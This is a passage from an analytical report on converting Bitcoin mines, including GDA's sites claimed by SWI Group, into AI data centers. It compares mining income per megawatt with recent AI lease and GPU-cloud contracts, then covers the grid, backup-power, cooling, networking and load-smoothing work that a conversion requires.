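Other sites have names but no published capacity. Baxtel lists a mine called Cholla in Ward County, Texas. *AiOnX Completes $500 Million Genesis Digital Assets Deal* (Oladimeji, 2026) mentions facilities in Rutherford, North Carolina, and Pacolet, South Carolina, though Pacolet may be one of the sites already in the table. Bitcoin News reported GDA operations in the Swedish towns of Örträsk and Norsjö.

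Baxtel also lists two pieces of undeveloped land in West Texas. Leon Creek is a 50-acre plot next to a substation near Fort Stockton. Long Draw, in Borden County, is next to a substation on the lines that carry the region's wind power. The state register lists both under companies with "DDH-Lonestar" in their names. Neither has a mine to convert, so if SWI's 1.3 GW includes them, part of what it bought was an ordinary development project.

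Expansion plans could account for much of the missing capacity. GDA said Pyote could grow to 370 MW, and in *Leading Bitcoin Miner GDA Unveils 60 MW Wind Energy-Powered Texas Data Center* (2024) it announced plans to expand Rowdy to as much as 400 MW. Both sites at their planned maximum would add 505 MW, bringing the total to 887 MW, or 68% of the 1.3 GW.

SWI attributed 900 MW to three "hyperscaler-grade" Texas sites, probably including Pyote and Rowdy. At their planned maximum, those two would supply 770 MW, leaving 130 MW for the third. But their reported capacity in 2025 was only 265 MW. SWI said it could deliver the 900 MW within two years, which would require a great deal of new power if Pyote and Rowdy are among the three sites. Baxtel's *GDA* shows expansions at Rowdy continuing through 2029.

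GDA's earlier plans are a reason for caution. In March 2022, Genesis Digital Assets (2022) announced a mine in Boden, Sweden, and expected it to have up to 100 MW online by 2024. Baxtel does not list Boden among the company's sites, and the only Swedish site with a published capacity has 8 MW.

### Fifteen sites and one campus

The 15 sites total 1.3 GW, an average of 87 MW each. The three large Texas sites average 300 MW, and the other 12 average only 33 MW.

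Many small sites are worth less to a large AI customer than one big site. A company training a model wants its GPUs close together, and a company that starts with one building often wants room for more. AMD's lease at Rockdale starts with 25 MW for computers and can grow to 200 MW. GDA's 18 MW facility in Anderson is too small for even the first stage of that lease.

Costs also rise with the number of sites. Each needs its own fiber, security, maintenance staff and backup power, and its owner has to deal with the local utility and officials. The miner IREN avoided much of this duplication at Sweetwater 1, a single 1.4 GW site in West Texas. It energized the site in 2026, according to Baxtel's *IREN Horizon 1*.

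An AI cloud could serve users from a small site, such as a 20 MW building, and a company with sites in several states is less exposed to any one storm or regulator. But SWI would need to find many smaller customers to fill such small sites, or keep mining there.

### What SWI counts in its totals

The breakdown below of SWI's June total of 3.6 GW combines its figures for GDA with those that Stoneweg Europe Stapled Trust gave for AiOnX in April:

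| Part of the June total | MW |
| --- | --- |
| GDA: in use for Bitcoin mining | 645 |
| GDA: other energized or approved capacity | 655 |
| AiOnX: power secured for planned data centers | 1,696 |
| AiOnX: planned capacity without secured power | 563 |
| Total | 3,559 |

Only 18% of the total was in use, all of it for Bitcoin mining. The total also counts every site in full, although SWI has partners in some of them and owned only 38.3% of GDA at the time. Weighted by SWI's ownership, the total is about 2.5 GW.

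On 13 August, SWI Group raised the total to more than 4 GW. SWI Group (2026), a fuller version of the announcement, attributed this capacity to AiOnX's projects and GDA's "electrified and interconnected land reserves", but gave no figure for either. If the new total included SWI's lower estimate of about 1.2 GW for GDA, AiOnX would account for more than 2.8 GW, at least 0.5 GW above its June figure. SWI may have enlarged its European plans or added undeveloped land in Texas. But on 31 August, when announcing a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, SWI Group again put its capacity at 3.6 GW.

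## What the same power earns from mining and from AI

A grid connection is worth what its owner can earn from the electricity. At early December 2026 prices, a megawatt of typical mining machines would bring in about $347,000 a year, while the electricity alone would cost $438,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). At Beacon Point, a campus that the Bitcoin miner Hut 8 is building in Texas, each megawatt of grid power should bring in an average of $1.3 million a year in rent, and the tenant also pays the running costs. But Hut 8 has to pay for a data center before it can collect that rent, whereas a working mine can keep running with its existing equipment.

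### What a megawatt earns from mining

Miners measure their income by hashprice, the daily revenue from a fixed amount of computing power. The usual unit is one petahash per second (PH/s), which means a thousand trillion guesses a second. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula:

hashprice = (new bitcoins per block + fees per block) × blocks per day ÷ total computing power of all miners × Bitcoin price

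In early December, miners earned 3.125 new bitcoins per block, plus fees that added less than 1%. The network is designed to produce 144 blocks a day, and its miners were running about 1.04 million PH/s in total, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). One PH/s therefore earned about 0.000436 bitcoins a day, worth about $19 at the 5 December price of $43,230 reported in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026). An index from Luxor, a mining services company, showed $19.04 on 6 December, according to Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026).

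Income per megawatt also depends on the efficiency of the machines. A reasonable middle case is a machine that uses 20 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses), since the two Bitmain models that Belov compares use 13.5 joules (the newer) and 23 (the older). A megawatt is a million joules per second, so it can power 50,000 terahashes per second, or 50 PH/s. At $19.04 a day per PH/s, the machines earn $952 a day, or about $347,000 a year. Running them all year takes 8,760 megawatt-hours, which costs $263,000 at 3 cents per kWh and $438,000 at 5 cents.

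Here is the same calculation for four dates, with each day's hashprice held for a full year:

| Date | Hashprice | Revenue per MW per year | Left after electricity at 3 cents | Left after electricity at 5 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | $49.00 | $894,000 | $631,000 | $456,000 |
| End of August 2026 | $39.33 | $718,000 | $455,000 | $280,000 |
| 29 November 2026 | $25.93 | $473,000 | $210,000 | $35,000 |
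| 6 December 2026 | $19.04 | $347,000 | $85,000 | −$91,000 |

At the December hashprice, the example machine breaks even when electricity costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Belov put the break-even price at 5.9 cents for the newer Bitmain model and 3.5 cents for the older one. Break-even prices have fallen quickly. VanEck's *Mid-December 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025) reported that a popular machine from 2022 broke even at about 12 cents in December 2024 and 7.7 cents a year later. By December 2026, the same machine broke even at about 3.7 cents.

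One reason for the long decline is the halving. About every four years, the Bitcoin software halves the number of new coins per block, most recently from 6.25 to 3.125 in April 2024. With the old reward, the example megawatt would have cleared about $250,000 a year at 5 cents, even at December's low Bitcoin price. The true figure would be lower, because a larger reward would have attracted more miners. Higher transaction fees could offset the lost coins, but according to CoinLab, October 2026 was the sixteenth straight month in which fees made up less than 1% of miners' rewards. CoinLab expects the next halving around April 2028, only a few months after some of the AI data centers in this section are due to open.

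The Bitcoin price has a more immediate effect. Revenue moves in proportion to it, but the electricity bill is fixed in dollars, so the margin swings much more than the price. Bitcoin and hashprice both fell by about 27% between 30 November and 5 December. At 3 cents per kWh, that cut the example megawatt's margin by 60% in a week. In the week to 2 November, hashprice had still been about $33, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026).

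When miners switch off, the remaining miners gradually earn more because the Bitcoin software lowers difficulty, the average number of guesses it takes to add a block. The software resets difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which are meant to take 14 days, and lowers it if they arrive late. In the second half of November, they took 13 days, so the software raised difficulty by 7.61%, and BTC Mining Markets calculated that each PH/s would earn 7.08% fewer bitcoins from then on.

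After a price crash, this may not be enough to make mining profitable. Belov reported that the next difficulty adjustment was likely to be a cut of 6.59%. That would raise hashprice to about $20.40, but the example megawatt would still lose $66,000 a year with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Difficulty would have to fall by about 21% for it to break even without a recovery in the Bitcoin price.

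### The case for continuing to mine

Difficulty has recently fallen by almost that much. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reported that it fell 19.9% between its November 2025 peak and late July 2026, as some miners shut down and others switched their power to AI. Miners who kept going earned about 25% more bitcoin from the same machines.

The relief didn't last. Bitcoin rose 25% in August and hashprice climbed from $31.63 to $39.33, as Harper, Dorey and colleagues reported in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2026). By the end of October, difficulty was only about 5% below its peak. Owners of idle machines had presumably switched them back on. A miner that converts a site to AI can also sell its old machines to someone with cheaper power. Less competition therefore helps the remaining miners but also encourages others to return.

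Low capital cost is a stronger argument for mining. GDA already owns its machines and buildings. The miner CleanSpark expects to spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt on a data center for an AI tenant, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity* (2026).

Riot Platforms (2026), one of the largest American miners, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it spent $49,912 on power and other direct costs for each bitcoin it mined, while the coins were worth $71,667 on average. Including depreciation on its machines raises the cost to $90,631. Riot sensibly ignores depreciation when it decides whether to run the machines, because switching them off would not recover their purchase price. But a company that loses money after depreciation has little reason to buy new machines. At the 5 December price of $43,230, Riot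 would not even have covered its direct costs unless it had cut them since the summer.

At least in Texas, miners can also earn money by cutting their electricity use when the grid needs power. Riot received $31.1 million for this in the first half of 2026, equal to 21% of what it spent on electricity for mining. The payments slightly exceeded its $30.2 million of other direct costs, such as wages, repairs and insurance. A Texas mine with similar payments would therefore keep roughly the margins in the table, even though the table counts only electricity costs. But the income is irregular, and Riot's fell from $21.0 million in the first quarter to $10.1 million in the second.

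Miners can also limit their exposure to the Bitcoin price by hedging, which they can do by selling their future computing power at a price agreed today. In *Hashprice At All Time Lows*, Harper and Farahani suggested that miners consider hedging after hashprice fell to $35.06 in November 2025. Hashprice is now lower than that.

Mining therefore makes most sense for an owner with cheap electricity and machines it has already paid for. Mining can bring in some income while the owner looks for an AI tenant.

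### Three products for AI customers

The owner of a powered site can sell to AI companies in three ways. They differ mainly in how much the owner builds and buys before the customer arrives:

| | Land and power | Finished building | GPU cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds the data center | Tenant | Site owner | Site owner |
| Who buys the chips | Tenant | Tenant | Site owner |
| Who loses if the chips are idle or outdated | Tenant | Tenant, as long as it can pay the rent | Customer during a fixed contract, and site owner at all other times |
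| Usual contract | Ground lease, often for decades | Lease of 10 to 20 years | Anything from hourly rental to about five years |

An owner who leases land and power provides the ground, the grid connection and perhaps a substation. The tenant puts up the building and installs its own chips. This option takes the least money and skill from the owner, and rent can start early because the owner has little to finish. But the rent is the lowest of the three, and the owner gives up the connection for a long time. If power becomes even scarcer, most of the benefit goes to the tenant.

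In a lease of a finished building, the owner also pays for the structure, the electrical equipment and the cooling, and the tenant installs the chips. The owner takes the risk that construction will run late or over budget. Most of the large leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays operating expenses, taxes and insurance on top of rent, as The Next Web explained in *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase*. The Beacon Point lease is also "take-or-pay" and does not let the tenant end it without cause, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Hut 8 Lands $9.8 Billion, 15-Year Lease*. The tenant must keep paying even if its chips are idle.

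The landlord still bears some risk from changes in technology. A tenant may replace its chips several times during a 15-year lease, and each generation may need different cooling and more power per rack. When the lease ends, the landlord must find a tenant or buyer for a building from the 2020s.

A GPU cloud operator buys the chips too and sells computing. Its revenue per megawatt is far higher, but so is its upfront cost. If it rents GPUs by the hour, it loses money whenever they are idle, and its prices may fall as soon as better chips come out. A long contract with one large customer removes much of that risk for a few years.

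The miner IREN signed such a contract with Microsoft in November 2025. Microsoft agreed to pay about $9.7 billion over five years, 20% of it in advance, to use GPUs at IREN's campus in Childress, Texas. IREN agreed to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. Microsoft bears the risk of idle chips for the five years. After that, IREN will own five-year-old GPUs that could earn substantial income or be nearly worthless, depending on how fast chips improve and how scarce computing is.

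### What recent contracts pay

The table below compares six leases with the IREN contract. Its last column shows the total value per megawatt per year. "Critical IT" means power that reaches the computers, after cooling and electrical losses.

| Site owner and site | Customer | Term (years) | MW | Total value | Value per MW per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville, Georgia | Unnamed technology company | 20 | 175 critical IT | $6.6 billion | $1.89 million |
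| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | Unnamed AI lab | 20 | 191 critical IT | $9.1 billion | $2.38 million |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | AMD | 10 | 25 critical IT | $311 million | $1.24 million |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas (first phase) | Unnamed investment-grade company | 15 | 352 critical IT | $9.8 billion | $1.86 million |
| Hut 8, River Bend | Fluidstack | 15 | 245 critical IT | $7.0 billion | $1.90 million |
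| Ionic Digital, Cedarvale, Texas | Nscale | 10 | 234, probably total | About $2 billion | $0.85 million |
| IREN, Childress, Texas (GPU cloud) | Microsoft | 5 | 200 critical IT | $9.7 billion | $9.70 million |

The totals leave out extension options, which headlines often include. Hut 8 (2026) said the first Beacon Point lease could be worth up to $25.1 billion, and The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* gives a maximum of $11.6 billion for Sandersville. But only the tenant can exercise an extension option, and it will probably do so only if the rent looks reasonable at the time.

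Comparing these leases with mining requires converting critical IT load into grid power. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026) reported that the first phase of Beacon Point needs about 500 MW from the utility to supply 352 MW to the computers. Beacon Point's rent of $1.86 million per MW of critical IT load is therefore about $1.31 million per MW of grid power, the figure at the start of this section. In the mining table, even at the June 2024 hashprice, mining earns only half as much per MW after paying for electricity at 3 cents per kWh.

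At the same rate, the 900 MW that SWI claims for the three Texas sites would earn about $1.2 billion a year in rent. That assumes SWI gets all of the power, builds the data centers and finds tenants as good as Hut 8's.

The averages also don't show how rents rise over time. The Beacon Point rent rises by 3% a year, according to Particle.news, and Hut 8 announced the same yearly increase for a second lease it signed there in July. With that increase, a total of $9.8 billion over 15 years implies a rent of about $1.5 million per MW in the first year and $2.3 million in the last. Longer leases therefore have higher averages, and the same starting rent would average 8% more over 20 years than over 15.

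Riot's second Rockdale lease appears to pay much better than the others, but the gap shrinks after costs. Under the contract, a "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement," Riot expects to keep $365 million to $411 million a year after operating expenses. That is $1.91 million to $2.15 million per MW, compared with $1.89 million at Sandersville, where the tenant pays nearly all operating expenses.

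Riot's lease to AMD is cheaper, at least in part because Riot had less to build. The company is installing AMD's computers in existing mining buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

The Ionic lease has the lowest price. Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale* describes the 234 MW as the site's full capacity, which suggests that the figure includes power for cooling. If Cedarvale needs as much extra power as Beacon Point, the rent is about $1.2 million per MW of critical IT load, still a third less than Hut 8 gets. Davis Polk, which advised Ionic, did not say who would pay for the building. The low price suggests that Nscale is paying for at least part of it, which would make the lease closer to one for land and power.

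IREN's $9.7 million per MW per year is about five times the typical rent for a finished building. The $5.8 billion cost of chips and related equipment, spread over the five years, comes to $5.8 million per MW per year. That leaves $3.9 million, still twice the rent, to pay for electricity, staff, the building and any interest.

### Margins of up to 85%

Supporters of conversion often cite profit margins of up to 85% for AI data centers. The leases show that such margins are possible, at least when measured by net operating income, as landlords do. Riot expects net operating income of $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion on revenue of $9.1 billion, a margin of 80% to 90%. The margin on the AMD lease is about 80%. CleanSpark predicts nearly 100%, and Hut 8 expects its net operating income at Beacon Point to equal all $9.8 billion of rent.

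Net operating income is the rent minus the cost of running the property, so it depends heavily on which costs the landlord pays. A triple-net landlord has almost no running costs, so nearly all of its rent counts as income. Blockonomi's *Riot Platforms Acquires Rockdale Site for $96M, Secures AMD Data Center Lease* describes the AMD lease as "modified gross", which usually means that the landlord pays some of the costs out of the rent. A lease with a 100% margin can therefore earn the landlord less than one with an 80% margin, if its rent is lower.

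More importantly, net operating income leaves out the cost of building the data center and the interest on the loans that pay for it. It also leaves out head office expenses and income tax. Suppose CleanSpark spends $11 million per MW, the middle of its estimate, and borrows all of it at an illustrative rate of 7%. Construction, spread over the 20-year lease, would cost $0.55 million per MW a year, and interest would cost another $0.77 million in the first year. CleanSpark would keep about $0.57 million, or 30%, of the average annual rent of $1.89 million per MW. That share would grow as it repaid the loan.

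Thirty percent is still a good return on a building with a reliable tenant. By coincidence, it is also Riot's margin from mining in the second quarter of 2026, before the cost of its machines. Comparing that 30% with an 85% margin on AI leaves out equipment in both cases, but an AI data center costs far more to build. With wear on the machines included, Riot's mining margin is −26%, so AI still comes out well ahead.

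For a GPU cloud, an 85% margin can be even more misleading, because it may leave out the chips. If IREN kept 85% of Microsoft's $9.7 billion after running costs, it would have $8.2 billion. Paying for the chips and related equipment would reduce that to $2.4 billion, or 25% of revenue. A 200 MW building at CleanSpark's estimated cost would use up most or all of that $2.4 billion. IREN would still own the building and the GPUs after five years, and its profit may depend on what they were then worth.

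Companies have good reason to choose the most flattering measure. Hut 8's shares rose by about 30% when it announced the first Beacon Point lease. ChinaTechNews.com reported that a group of mining stocks gained 56% in early 2026 while Bitcoin fell 17%, because investors increasingly valued miners for their power supply.

### Choosing a product and a tenant

The choice usually depends first on how much money the owner can raise. An owner that can't borrow much can lease out land and power, or keep mining. Leasing out a finished building requires large loans and people who know how to build data centers. A GPU cloud also requires billions of dollars for chips, along with engineers to run them and a sales team to find customers if no single company takes all the capacity.

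Site size matters too. The leases for finished buildings at Sandersville, Beacon Point and River Bend each cover at least 175 MW of critical IT load, which takes roughly 250 MW of grid power at Beacon Point's ratio of grid power to IT load. Most of GDA's sites are much too small for that and would suit a modest GPU cloud or mining better. An owner with many sites can also combine uses, for example by leasing out the largest and mining at the rest.

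The choice between being a landlord and a cloud operator also depends largely on appetite for risk. A landlord collects a steady rent but doesn't profit if GPU prices rise. A cloud operator can profit from rising prices, but it could be left with expensive chips that customers don't want.

A tenant's credit rating can matter as much to a landlord as the rent. A $9.8 billion lease is paid over 15 years, so its value depends on whether the tenant can keep paying. An investment-grade rating means a rating agency considers default fairly unlikely. Lenders will usually lend more, and at a lower rate, against rent from such a tenant. On a building that costs $11 million per MW, one percentage point of interest comes to $110,000 per MW a year, or about 6% of CleanSpark's rent.

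Many AI companies are too young or unprofitable to have an investment-grade rating. A landlord can still accept them if a stronger company provides a backstop, a promise to cover any rent the tenant does not pay. In July 2026, Hut 8 (2026) said that investment-grade companies either leased or backstopped all of its contracted AI capacity. The Beacon Point tenant has its own investment-grade rating, so the backstop must apply to Fluidstack, the AI cloud company at River Bend.

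Riot also needed an investment-grade backstop, which it was still finalizing when it announced its lease in August. It had a temporary $573 million loan from Morgan Stanley to start work. Riot's tenant is Anthropic, according to AskFuzz's *Anthropic Secures $9.1B AI Deal With Riot Platforms*, which cites a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. CleanSpark avoided the need for a backstop by signing directly with a highly rated company, as it stressed in *Secures twenty-year triple-net (NNN) lease totaling $6.6 billion in contracted revenue* (2026).

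Without a strong tenant or a backstop, a landlord could lose a lot of money. If the Beacon Point tenant stopped paying after five years, Hut 8 would have collected about $7.9 million per MW, less than CleanSpark expects its own data center to cost per MW. Hut 8 would then have to find a new tenant, possibly while other landlords were doing the same.

A high rating doesn't protect a landlord that fails to deliver. Hut 8 has to hand over the first data hall at Beacon Point in the third quarter of 2027, a timetable The Next Web called "aggressive".

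## What has to be rebuilt

An AI tenant can use a mine's land and power supply, but little else. The accounts of Core Scientific, the Bitcoin miner that owns the Denton site, give an idea of how much a conversion destroys. Its *Form 10-Q/A*, a corrected quarterly report, cut the value of its property and equipment at the end of March 2025 by about $127.3 million, or about a fifth, because the company had kept counting assets that it had committed to demolish.

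The table follows the electricity from the grid to the chips:

| Part of the site | What a typical mine has | What usually happens to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connection | The right to draw a fixed amount of power | Kept |
| Substation and main transformers | Enough for the load, often with no spare | Kept, often with additions |
| Switchboards, panels and cables | Many small circuits | Mostly replaced |
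| Batteries and generators | None | Added |
| Buildings | Sheds or containers open to outside air | Shell kept at best |
| Cooling | Fans | Scrapped in favor of liquid cooling |
| Network | A modest internet connection and cheap switches | Replaced |
| Security | Fences and cameras | Upgraded |
| ASICs | Thousands of mining machines | Sold, moved to another mine or scrapped |

### Grid connection, substation and distribution

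A converted site can keep its grid connection, but grid operators have more reason to worry about an AI data center than about a mine. When the grid voltage dips for a fraction of a second, a data center's protective equipment may switch the whole building to batteries, suddenly removing a large load from the grid. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transmission fault in July 2024 made data centers drawing 1.5 GW in Northern Virginia disconnect at once. ERCOT has calculated that losing 2.0 to 2.6 GW this way could destabilize the Texas grid. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists ERCOT among the operators that require large customers to stay connected through brief faults, so a converted site needs equipment that can do so.

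A mine's substation may be large enough for AI but lack a spare transformer. Denton needed more than a transformer; according to CoStar News, the plans included two new substations on the site and significant rerouting of its transmission lines, expected to be finished between 2027 and 2029. The site could open before that work was due to finish, and all 262 MW of computing was running by July 2026.

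GDA's Pyote mine may be better placed, because its substation can carry about twice the power the mine was due to use. If that capacity comes from two equal transformers, either could carry the whole load while the other was out of service. SWI would lose this backup if it expanded the site to 370 MW without adding a third transformer.

Beyond the substation, smaller transformers lower the voltage again, and switchboards and panels divide the power among the computers. A mine divides it into small amounts because an ordinary mining machine draws only about 3.5 kilowatts (kW). AI equipment needs far more power in one place, and the amount is growing quickly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Each of its smallest distribution panels supplies up to 197.5 kW, which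 is enough for four of Meta's GPU racks but less than one of NVIDIA's current racks can draw.

### Backup power and redundancy

Most mines have no batteries, generators or fuel to keep them running when the grid fails, according to *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. They usually have no spare power or cooling equipment either.

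An AI data center typically has two layers of backup. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over within milliseconds and last for some minutes. Diesel or gas generators need perhaps half a minute to start, then run for as long as they have fuel. Supplying an entire 100 MW site would take 34 generators of 3 MW each. Some owners save money by backing up only the cooling, storage and network, and letting the GPUs stop. This interruption is easier to accept when training a model than when running a chatbot.

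Engineers describe spare equipment in terms of N, the number of units a site needs at full load. A site with N+1 has one spare, N+2 has two, and 2N has a complete second set. Suppose a building needs ten generators, and each has a 98% chance of starting. With ten, the chance of full power is 82%. An eleventh raises it to 98%, and a twelfth to 99.8%. These figures assume that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel could stop all twelve.

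Spare units also let technicians repair equipment without turning off the computers. A site is "concurrently maintainable" if this is possible for every component, which is the main requirement for Tier III on the Uptime Institute's scale of I to IV.

Applied Digital, a former mining company, designed its first AI building in North Dakota to this standard. The building has two utility feeds and N+2 redundancy for most of its mechanical equipment. Cooling needs backup as much as the computers do, because GPUs running without it would overheat very quickly. The building therefore stores 360,000 gallons of chilled water for power cuts, enough to absorb the heat of a 100 MW load for about nine and a half minutes if the water can warm by 10°C.

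### Cooling and buildings

The next table compares the power of mining and AI equipment. The figure for ordinary data centers comes from Core Scientific's annual report (*Form 10-K*). The figures for NVIDIA's racks come from documents by the server makers Lenovo and Supermicro, including Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

| Equipment | Power (kW) | Cooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
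| One ordinary mining machine | About 3.5 | Air |
| Rack in a traditional data center | 5 to 15 | Air |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack | 125 to 135 | Mostly liquid |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 rack | 136 | 118 kW liquid, 18 kW air |
| Liquid-cooled mining rack at Hut 8's Vega site | Up to 180 | Liquid |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 227 (cooling capacity) | Liquid |

Air can't practically cool the largest of these racks. Removing 227 kW with air that warms by 15°C would take about 12.5 cubic meters of air per second. Pushing that much air through the front of a rack would create a wind of about 21 miles per hour, and the heat would still have to get from a few small chips into the air. Water that warms by the same amount can carry the same heat at a flow of 3.6 liters, or about a gallon, per second.

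In direct-to-chip cooling, a coolant flows through metal plates that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps the coolant and transfers its heat to a separate water loop, which runs to cooling equipment outdoors. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes a CDU that can remove 1,800 kW, enough for about eight racks. The CDU has two power feeds and two pumps, either of which is enough on its own.

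A mine's fans may still have some use with older GPUs. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends that data centers converting to AI keep their air cooling for the 10–30% of heat that comes from memory, storage and other parts. But this advice is meant for ordinary data centers, which circulate chilled and filtered air indoors, while many mines draw in dusty outside air through their walls. And in NVIDIA's newest racks, liquid removes all the heat.

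The new racks can accept cooling water as warm as 45°C (113°F), according to an NVIDIA datasheet. In most weather, outdoor radiators called dry coolers can supply this without chillers or evaporation, which would help at GDA's West Texas sites. But dry coolers leave the water several degrees warmer than the air, so on afternoons above roughly 100°F, a site there might need chillers or some evaporation.

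Meta installed liquid-cooled GPUs without a liquid cooling system for the whole building. It put 72 GPUs in each pair of racks and placed four more racks beside them to transfer heat from the liquid to the room's air. Supermicro sells similar liquid-to-air equipment for sites without cooling towers or a water supply. Such equipment could speed up a conversion, but it takes up a lot of floor space and the building still needs strong air conditioning.

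The buildings often need as much work as the cooling. A mine can be little more than a roof over shelves, and some operators keep machines outdoors. AI equipment needs a sealed hall, fire protection and a strong floor, because a GB200 rack weighs about 3,000 pounds and stands on 7 square feet. Some unlikely buildings are reused, though. Core Scientific's data center in Marble, North Carolina, was a thread factory before it became a mine, according to the Cherokee Scout, a local newspaper.

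Vega, which Hut 8 opened in 2025, is a more modern mine. Its racks are liquid-cooled and denser than NVIDIA's GB200 racks, so the site already has pipes and heavy power circuits. But Hut 8 built it to Tier I, the lowest level, so even Vega would need backup power and spare equipment to satisfy most AI tenants.

### Why GPUs need a fast network

Mining machines barely need to communicate. Each one receives a small description of the block it is working on and occasionally sends back a result. If one machine's connection is slow or drops out for a minute, the others keep working.

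During training, each GPU works on part of the data or part of the model, and the GPUs must combine their results before any of them can start the next step. Meta gave every GPU 800 gigabits per second of bandwidth on a network reserved for this traffic, enough to send 100 gigabytes in a second. The same transfer would take more than 13 minutes over a one-gigabit office connection. Each GPU also has 200 gigabits per second on a separate network for storage and general traffic.

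Links within a rack are faster still. A GPU in a Vera Rubin rack can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others in the rack, nine times its bandwidth to other racks. The fastest links use copper, which can carry such signals only a short distance. This is one reason manufacturers pack so many GPUs together, even though the density makes cooling harder.

The network affects the design of the building too. Meta's GPU network has three layers of switches and uses 8–9% of the site's power. Some switchboards were more heavily loaded than others, but the engineers ruled out moving GPU racks to balance them because they would have had to re-lay too much fiber.

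The sites also need tighter security. A mine's operator mainly has to prevent theft, but an AI tenant also has to protect its models and its customers' data, so it will usually want controlled entry to each hall, records of who went in, and separate rooms for its network equipment.

### Smoothing the power swings

A mine's power use is almost constant because its machines work independently. GPUs in a large training run compute at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while exchanging results. The change takes milliseconds and can recur every few seconds.

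Power plants can't follow such swings. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 MW per minute, so a sudden change in demand disturbs the grid's voltage and frequency. Some grid operators limit how fast a large customer's load can change. Alberta's operator allows 10 MW per minute, according to Song and colleagues, and Denmark's allows up to 60. At Alberta's limit, the 28 MW drop would have to be spread over almost three minutes.

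Data centers can smooth their load at several points. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes capacitors near the chips that absorb the shortest fluctuations, and NVIDIA firmware that makes GPUs raise and lower their power gradually. Racks can also store energy to steady their power, and the Vera Rubin rack has 20 times more of this storage, according to an NVIDIA blog post. A large battery at the substation can protect the grid from slower swings, but it doesn't protect the wiring inside the data center.

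Meta chose software that gives GPUs pointless calculations during the pauses, drawing up to about 800 watts (W) per GPU, and backs off when real work resumes. On a cluster spanning the whole site, it removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%, but it wastes electricity. Jensen and colleagues propose a battery and an electrical filter for each rack, which would avoid the waste and keep working if the software crashed. However, they tested this on a prototype rated at 10 kW, less than a twentieth of the power of a Vera Rubin rack.

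### A 100 MW mine as an AI site

Suppose the owner of a 100 MW mine wants to fill it with Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, each containing 72 GPUs. Supermicro sells these in units of 16 racks. Each unit needs 5 MW, including power for its share of the network and storage equipment.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid power | | 100 MW |
| Critical IT load at a PUE of 1.3 | 100 ÷ 1.3 | 76.9 MW |
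| Complete 5 MW units | 76.9 ÷ 5, rounded down | 15 |
| GPU racks | 15 × 16 | 240 |
| GPUs | 240 × 72 | 17,280 |

The mine would have had roughly 28,000 machines. The 240 racks replacing them would fit in a fairly small hall, though pumps, electrical rooms and generators would need much more space.

A PUE of 1.3 may be optimistic. Operators usually quote PUE as a yearly average, but the grid connection has to cover the hottest afternoon, when cooling uses the most power. Core Scientific expects to lease out about 920 MW of its 1.4 GW of grid capacity, or 1.52 MW of grid capacity per leased megawatt. At that ratio, the 100 MW site would have 66 MW for computing, enough for 13 units, or 14,976 GPUs. But Meta planned to use only a tenth of its power for cooling, although it sometimes needed more in summer. The site could also hold more than 15 units if Supermicro's 5 MW already includes some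 of the cooling.

The choice of GPU makes an even bigger difference. In March 2026, Core Scientific's chief operating officer said that about 130 MW at Denton supported more than 50,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Vera Rubin, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). At that ratio, 76.9 MW would support about 29,600 GPUs. At Meta's ratio of 83,000 GPUs to 150 MW, it would support about 42,600. Neither site would necessarily do more work than one with 17,280 newer GPUs, because NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin can train a large model with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200, though a manufacturer's forecast for its own product probably reflects the best case.

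Meta fits in so many GPUs partly because it runs them below full power. Its engineers calculated that lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W per GPU would reduce each GPU's performance by 5%. But the site could then hold more GPUs, and its total output would rise by 9%. The operator of a converted mine has the same incentive, because the site's grid connection is fixed.

GDA's 195 MW Pyote mine would have 150 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.3, enough for 30 units, or 34,560 Vera Rubin GPUs.

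### Retrofitting a hall or building beside it

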